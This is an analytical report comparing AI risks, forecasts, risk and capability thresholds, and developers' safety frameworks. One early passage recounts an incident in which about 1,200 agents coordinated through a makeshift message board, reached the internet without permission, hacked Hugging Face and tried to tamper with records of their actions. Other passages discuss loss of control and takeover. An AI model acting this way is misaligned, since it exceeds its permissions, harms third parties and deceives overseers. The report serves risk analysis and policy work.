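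| Warning signs | Foiled plots, suspicious orders, more success in laboratory trials | Linked fake accounts, identical false claims | Less time with friends, more severe loneliness | Faster research, less human checking, agents that exceed their instructions |
| Past cases to learn from | Small attacks and natural epidemics | Many campaigns, few with a measured effect | Television and social media, which differ from chatbots | None of the whole process; a few incidents with agents |
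| Kind of evidence | Laboratory trials, police records, expert estimates | Persuasion trials, exposed campaigns | Trials lasting weeks, surveys lasting a year | Company data, economic models, forecasts |
| Worst credible outcome | Many millions of deaths | A stolen election, or a false alarm that starts a war | Widespread isolation and less ability to act together | Permanent loss of control, or human extinction |
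| Reversibility | Societies can recover, but the dead can't | Often, if fair elections continue | Partly, over years | Possibly none |
| Who can defend | Health services, police, DNA suppliers, AI developers | Platforms, journalists, AI developers | Users, families, schools, app companies | A few AI companies and governments |

People who worry about self-improvement care most about reversibility. If a companion app harms its users, the company can change it and some users may go back to their friends, but people who lose control of AI systems that can resist correction may be unable to regain it. An analyst who considers permanent loss of control far worse than any recoverable disaster can reasonably prioritize it even if it is unlikely. Someone who thinks its probability is close to zero, or that people would regain control, has less reason to prioritize it.

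The kinds of evidence differ just as much. Researchers can test how much a chatbot helps novices produce virus samples in a laboratory, but they can't run repeated trials of an AI takeoff. They can measure parts of the self-improvement loop, such as how much a new model speeds up AI research. The case that fast progress could lead to a loss of control rests mostly on argument and small incidents.

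In the best-documented incident, in July 2026, OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work separately on cybersecurity tests. As Chan and colleagues recount, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. This is evidence that agents can act together outside their instructions, but much weaker evidence that AI systems would seek lasting power or could keep it.

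Defence against self-improvement also depends on unusually few people. A school can teach pupils about chatbots and a hospital can store masks, but neither can inspect the training of an unreleased model. If a handful of companies fail to act, or hide what they find, outsiders may not know there is anything to respond to.

### Why the probabilities do not form a ranking

The best-known attempt to put such risks on one scale was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts debated risks to humanity for several months. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reported these median forecasts for the period up to 2100. The experts' figures come from specialists in each risk.

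| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| An engineered pathogen does so | 0.8% | 3% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| An engineered pathogen causes human extinction | 0.01% | 1% |

Experts and superforecasters both thought AI was a greater danger than pathogens. The experts estimated that AI was three times as likely as pathogens to cause extinction, while the superforecasters estimated that it was 38 times as likely. Their views barely converged after months of discussion.

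The tournament took place before ChatGPT's release, and its participants predicted AI progress poorly. The Forecasting Research Institute checked the short-term questions in 2025 and found that superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This is a reason to doubt the forecasts' timing, but the participants could still be right that extinction is unlikely.

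A later survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), instead questioned 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median researcher put the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5%. When the question specified that this would happen because humans could not control AI, the median was 10%, even though the narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one. Different respondents answered the two questions, so no individual was inconsistent, but the wording evidently moved the median by five percentage points, as much as the first estimate itself.

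More recent forecasts deal with steps on the way to harm. Cunningham and colleagues report that in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters 8%, that the growth rate of a key measure of AI progress would triple by 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark estimated a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

Clark's 60% is a forecast for an AI capability that might harm nobody, while Righetti's 0.15% a year is an estimate for an epidemic, started by a lone attacker without AI's help, that kills more than 10,000 people. To compare the two risks, an analyst would also need to know how likely a system with that capability is to get out of control and how much damage it would then do.

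Comparing estimates that cover different periods is also misleading. At 0.15% a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in 75 years is about 11% (1 − 0.9985⁷⁵). That is far above the tournament's 0.8% or 3% for engineered pathogens, even though the tournament covered states as well as lone attackers. The figures don't conflict, because the tournament's threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, while Righetti counts outbreaks that kill as few as 10,001.

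A shared threshold, like the tournament's death of a tenth of humanity, solves this problem but undercounts other kinds of harm. Manipulation and loneliness would score close to zero however much damage they did, because stolen elections and lost friendships don't kill people on that scale. The extinction questions would also not count a future in which everyone survives under the permanent rule of a machine or a dictator.

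### How the risks affect one another

Faster AI progress would bring dangerous abilities that can be misused sooner, while some defences would take as long as before. Suppose a model that could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus is four years away, and new vaccine factories would take three years, so they would be ready a year before the model. If AI research went three times as fast, the model would arrive in 16 months, and the world would be exposed for 20 months before the factories opened.

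Chan and colleagues give a reason to expect this mismatch in biology. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time. In cybersecurity, attack and defence are both mostly software and might keep pace. The order of discoveries also matters, because a takeoff could make an epidemic less deadly if AI improved medical treatment before it improved the design of dangerous viruses.

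Misuse could cause a catastrophe without recursive self-improvement. Slowing AI research would give defenders more time, but people could still misuse the open-weight models they have already downloaded.

Manipulation could weaken the response to the other risks. During an epidemic, health officials need people to believe them about symptoms and vaccines. If many people think AI faked the pictures from the hospitals, more of them will go to work ill. In a takeoff, a manipulator might need to persuade only a few people. Chan and colleagues warn that someone with secret access to the best systems could use them to manipulate key decision-makers, such as a minister about to order a pause. According to The Decoder, Anthropic expects that even without full self-improvement, AI could let a company of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more, and it warns of tailored manipulation campaigns in that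 future.

The link from the erosion of relationships is more speculative. People who rely on one assistant instead of friends might be easier for its owner to mislead, but the chatbot trials have not tested whether lonelier users are easier to manipulate politically.

These links make it easy to count the same harm twice. Suppose the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic is 0.2% without a takeoff and 1% during one, and there is a 20% chance that a takeoff is under way. The overall chance is:

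0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 1% = 0.36%

In this example, the possibility of a takeoff adds 0.16 percentage points to the risk. An analyst could count this increase under either biological attack or self-improvement, but counting it under both would exaggerate the total. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) treats AI takeover, destructive technologies, concentrated power and damage to people's shared understanding of the world as challenges that a single intelligence explosion could bring together. This grouping is useful when planning for a takeoff, but it could lead a planner to overlook the 0.2% yearly risk that the example assumes even without one.

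### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation. A decisive catastrophe comes from an abrupt, overwhelming event, typically a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative catastrophe builds up from smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance and lost trust. A society could survive any one of these harms, but together they weaken its ability to recover until it collapses under a shock it could once have absorbed. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe is similar, though it doesn't require a final shock.

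A simple model shows how the accumulative version works. Suppose a society has 100 points of resilience and collapses below 20. A war or an epidemic that removes 50 points would leave it with 50, and it would recover. But if AI harms remove 5 points a year and repairs restore only 3, resilience falls to 60 after 20 years. The same shock would then leave 10 points, and the society would collapse. An investigator who looked only at the last year would attribute the collapse to the shock and miss the earlier damage from AI.

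The argument's weak point is its assumption that damage outpaces repair. In the model, nothing would accumulate if repairs restored 5 points a year instead of 3. Societies repair themselves by passing laws and changing habits, and nobody has measured whether AI harms are outpacing those repairs. Researchers could test this by tracking how long institutions take to recover from comparable shocks, such as large cyberattacks or disputed elections. If recovery times kept growing as AI spread, and other causes could not explain the increase, Kasirzadeh's account would gain support.

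Recursive self-improvement is usually treated as a decisive risk, but it could also add to accumulative risks. Even a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could double the pace of progress. New harms might then arrive faster than societies could repair the old ones, even without an AI takeover.

### Whether attention to one risk takes from another

A June 2023 *Nature* editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that warnings of extinction distract from harms that are already happening and help technology companies influence regulation. People who worry about AI takeover sometimes make the reverse complaint, that arguments over deepfakes take time away from preparing for something worse.

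Warnings about catastrophic AI risk don't seem to distract the public from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three experiments with 10,800 people. Participants who read headlines about catastrophic AI risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more.

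The risks can still compete for money and staff. A biosecurity specialist who spends a year testing novices in a laboratory can't spend it studying how AI agents evade monitoring, and a legislature may pass only one AI law in a session. Surveys of readers don't measure how funders and legislators divide their time, so this part of the critics' argument remains open. The conflict is smaller where one measure serves several purposes. An outside inspector with access to a company's unreleased models could use one visit to test whether they help with viruses and how well they manipulate people, and to look for signs that research is accelerating. A study of loneliness would still need its own budget.

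## Setting thresholds and priorities

To use an estimate of risk in making decisions, a developer has to choose an acceptable level of risk and decide what to do if a model exceeds it. The developer also has to work out which abilities would take a model past that level, find a test for them, leave a margin for error, and prepare safeguards.

### From an acceptable risk to a test

Industries with long accident records set numerical risk limits. Under American aviation rules, a failure likely to destroy an airliner should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The country's nuclear regulator aims for no more than one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

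Righetti's model of lone attackers shows how the same approach might work for AI. Suppose a government decides that a new AI model may add at most 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. In the hand-calculated version of Righetti's model, each percentage-point increase in science graduates' laboratory success rate adds about 0.04 percentage points to that chance. If the AI model affects nothing else, it reaches the limit when it raises their success rate by five percentage points (0.2 ÷ 0.04 = 5).

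That threshold has no margin for error. If graduates' intent were at the top of its plausible range, each additional point of laboratory success would add about 0.13 points of risk, and the AI model would reach the limit after raising laboratory success by 1.5 points. A cautious government would therefore set the threshold at 1.5 points.

A lower threshold is also harder to test. If 7% of novices succeed without AI, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues, a simple trial would need about 540 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of five percentage points. To detect a gain of 1.5 points, it would need about 5,000 per group. The Hong trial was already slow and expensive with only 77 people in its larger group. Developers therefore rely mostly on cheaper tests, which can suggest that a model is close to a threshold but can't measure the gain.

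Developers also need to leave a margin for improvements a model may make between full assessments. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users keep finding ways to make it do more.

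There are two main kinds of safeguards. Security measures stop people from stealing or altering the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Deployment measures, such as refusals, monitoring and identity checks, limit what users can do with it. Google then assesses the remaining risk and, at its higher levels, requires a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptable. Safeguards can be expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing needs.

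### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The government's limit of 0.2 percentage points is a risk threshold, while the five-point gain in laboratory success is a capability threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares the two. Its example of a risk threshold is a rule that an AI system must not add more than a stated number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a stated amount of damage.

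They consider risk thresholds more principled because they refer directly to the harm people want to avoid. A risk threshold can also account for changes outside the model. If every company that makes synthetic DNA began to screen its customers, the same model would pose less risk even though its capabilities hadn't changed. And a limit on expected deaths could apply to both biological attacks and cyberattacks, whereas nobody can say directly what level of skill in virology is equivalent to a given level of skill in hacking.

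Capability thresholds are easier to apply than risk thresholds. A developer can test a model's abilities before release, but estimating the risk also requires figures such as the number of people who want to start an epidemic. A company that wanted to release a model could choose a low estimate of that number, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds that there is little historical data on AI and that it may fail in unprecedented ways.

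Koessler and colleagues recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. Companies would choose a risk threshold first, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for day-to-day decisions. This is sensible while risk estimates span a factor of a hundred, provided companies publish the risk threshold. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether a capability threshold reflects a low tolerance for deaths or an assumption that there are few attackers.

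It is also unclear who should choose the acceptable level of risk. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim, because the public bears the risk. Governments have not settled the matter. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that it was still unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate. Companies have mostly set their own thresholds.

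### Thresholds for biology and automated research

Google's framework, now in version 3.1, is built around "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. In April 2026, Google added a lower "tracked" level for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

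OpenAI has two thresholds for biological risk. A model is "High" if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021. It is "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development.

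Both companies also have levels for AI that does AI research. OpenAI's Critical threshold includes a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. METR's estimate for Anthropic, a doubling in a year on well-specified tasks, is well short of this, though it uses a different baseline. Google's highest level is a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at a similar cost. Meta puts automated research under loss of control, because new abilities might emerge faster than its staff could test for them.

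Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The policy still has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for automated research, but it relies more on published risk reports. Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, partly because a pause by one company may achieve little if its competitors continue.

Other companies' frameworks also take competitors' actions into account. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions limit a race to the bottom but don't rule one out, since a developer could still lower its safeguards almost to the level of the weakest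 competitor's.

Astra was the first model to reach one of OpenAI's Critical thresholds, the one for cybersecurity. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached a Critical threshold. It was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, when preliminary evidence suggested that Astra, then unreleased, might qualify, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company paused some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and stopped many Astra-related projects until they met a tougher security standard. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and described stronger safeguards for release. The threshold changed how OpenAI acted, but the company's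 own leaders decided when the safeguards were good enough.

### Why security levels are not a ranking of harm

Google recommends a level of security for each capability level, based on a scale developed by RAND:

| Google's capability level | Recommended security | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 2+ | Defences are hard to build, but the attackers who would gain most are unlikely to be able to steal the model |
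| Cyberattack | 2+ | States might want the model, but automated defences can adapt |
| Harmful manipulation | 2+ | Harm is slower, and society can defend itself |
| Accelerated AI research | 3 | A thief could progress to more powerful models |
| Fully automated AI research | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon gain capabilities far beyond the other levels |

Manipulation therefore gets a lower security level than automated research but the same level as biological weapons, for different reasons. For biological weapons, Google expects that a leak would do a lot of damage but that the most likely users would find theft difficult. For manipulation, it expects people to have time to respond, so it doesn't think very costly security is justified. Google does not claim that the two harms are equally bad.

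The argument about manipulation is weaker when timing matters. Journalists can expose a campaign that runs for a year, but they may not have time to expose one that reaches voters the day before an election. The argument about biological weapons assumes that whoever steals the model does not share it. If a state stole the weights and someone then leaked them, a lone attacker would not need to steal anything.

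### Whether manipulation needs a threshold

Google introduced its manipulation level in September 2025. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) say it builds on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people. A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially. Google doesn't say how large a change in beliefs would count, so an outsider can't use the persuasion trials to check whether a model has reached the level.

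OpenAI had done the opposite five months earlier, when it removed persuasion from its framework. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet the criteria of the framework, which covers only severe harm, meaning an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It also thought many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole, such as ways to label the origin of online material. It said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

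The decision drew criticism. Fortune (2025) quotes the AI policy researcher Shyam Krishna, who said OpenAI "appears to be shifting its approach". In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepted that persuasion partly needs a response from society but said this did not excuse OpenAI from tracking it. He noted that the old framework's Critical threshold described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI did not even keep persuasion as a "research category", its label for risks that need more study before it can track them.

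OpenAI's definition of severe harm makes it almost inevitable that the company would not track persuasion, because a stolen election need not kill anyone or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. But some cases of persuasion could meet the definition, such as a false intelligence report that starts a war. Persuasion is also easier to measure than many of the abilities OpenAI does track, as trials with tens of thousands of people have shown. Listing it as a research category would have been a reasonable compromise.

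OpenAI hasn't reversed the decision in its recent documents. Its September statement on Astra still linked to the 2025 framework. In October, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including human agency, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Under the new version, models should help users make their own decisions, though OpenAI admits its current models don't fully follow it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes containment, monitoring and measures to block misuse.

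Meta has no domain for political manipulation, but it counts large-scale scams as a cybersecurity risk. In one of its scenarios, AI runs tens of thousands of realistic social media and financial accounts and gradually wins victims' trust. A covert political operator could use much the same system, but Meta's threshold applies only if the result is large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

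The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It lists four systemic risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories commit to setting risk tiers and leaving a safety margin, but they choose the levels themselves.

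The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) had found an emerging consensus on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI, with no mention of manipulation. Developers still disagree about it:

| | Biological attack | Manipulation | Automated AI research | Erosion of relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Exploratory | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Removed in 2025 | Yes | No |
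| Meta | Yes | Scams only | Under loss of control | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| EU code | Yes | Yes | Under loss of control | Not named |

### How companies and governments handle relationships

Companies deal with the erosion of relationships mainly through product rules. OpenAI, for example, has trained ChatGPT to encourage contact with other people, and a post listed on its *Safety* page in October 2026 announced new protections for teenagers. A company can change such rules quickly, but it can also weaken them if users complain or leave.

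Governments have begun to regulate companion chatbots directly. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a child, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

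China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The December 2025 draft required providers to watch for emotional dependence, step in when users showed signs of addiction, and remind people to take a break after two continuous hours of use. This addresses the slow harm more directly than California's law does, because it requires providers to look for dependence itself. But providers have to monitor intimate conversations to detect it, which creates a privacy risk.

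Families have also sued AI companies after a child's suicide. A Florida mother sued Character.AI in 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son and settled in 2026, and the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI in 2025. Such cases can make companies more careful, but a plaintiff has to show an identifiable injury and who caused it. A student who slowly loses touch with her friends is unlikely to sue, and her friends have even less reason to.

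### Lower severity or a poor fit

The threshold may be missing because the harm is less severe. Much of it can be reversed, and trials lasting a few weeks have found small or inconsistent effects. A company with limited safety staff could reasonably assign them to biological threats first.

The other explanation is that a capability threshold is the wrong tool. It works best when a new ability makes a new kind of harm possible, but a chatbot doesn't need expert-level skill to keep someone company. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people became most attached when the model was moderately friendly, and anyone could already download that model's weights. The damage depends more on how many people use a chatbot, how long they use it and what it replaces.

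OpenAI's criteria, like Meta's, exclude slow, partly reversible harm regardless of its size. Meta says the harms it leaves out for such reasons "remain serious". The lack of a threshold for a harm is therefore poor evidence that the harm is minor, though it isn't evidence that the harm is severe either.

A threshold based on measured effects would fit better. A company could randomly give some consenting users a less friendly version of its chatbot, and commit to changing the standard version if its users became lonelier than the other group by more than 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting a difference that small would take about 6,300 people in each group. That is far too many for most laboratory trials in biology, but few for a company with hundreds of millions of users. The company would still have to persuade participants to answer surveys for months, and it would have to let outsiders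 check the results.

### How to divide effort

An organisation that wants to reduce these risks has to decide where another $10 million would do the most good. Expected harm is a starting point, but a large risk may be hard to reduce. Extra money also tends to achieve more in a neglected field, because the first researchers usually find the easiest improvements. An extra $10 million doubles the budget of a field that has $10 million, but adds only 1% to one that has $1 billion.

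The organisation must also decide how much extra weight to give the worst outcomes. In the invented example below, harm is measured in arbitrary units per year, and "permanent" harm is harm from which society can't recover. The last column already reflects how neglected each risk is, so scoring neglect separately would count it twice.

| Risk | Recoverable harm | Permanent harm | Share of the harm that $10 million removes |
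|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | 60 | 5 | 1% |
| Mass manipulation | 40 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Erosion of relationships | 100 | 0 | 0.8% |
| Recursive self-improvement | 10 | 20 | 0.5% |

The benefit of spending $10 million on a risk is:

(recoverable harm + weight × permanent harm) × share removed

If permanent harm counts ten times as much, for example, the benefit for biological attack is (60 + 10 × 5) × 1% = 1.10. The ranking depends on the weight:

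| Risk | Weight of 1 | Weight of 10 | Weight of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | 0.65 | **1.10** | 5.60 |
| Mass manipulation | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Erosion of relationships | **0.80** | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Recursive self-improvement | 0.15 | 1.05 | **10.05** |

Three organisations could agree on every fact in the first table and still choose three different priorities.

Changing a factual estimate can also change the ranking. With a weight of 10, biological attack is only slightly ahead of self-improvement. If $10 million removed 0.6% of the risk from self-improvement instead of 0.5%, the benefit would rise to 1.26 and self-improvement would come first. Nobody can estimate these percentages precisely enough to rely on such a small lead.

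An organisation may do more good by dividing its money among several risks than by spending it all on the top-ranked one. Suppose the weight is 10 and each further $10 million spent on the same risk does half as much good as the last. The first $10 million should go to biological attack (a benefit of 1.10), the second to self-improvement (1.05) and the third to relationships (0.80), because a second $10 million for biological attack would bring a benefit of only 0.55. These figures also depend on the organisation's skills, since a public health institute can do more about epidemics than about AI research.
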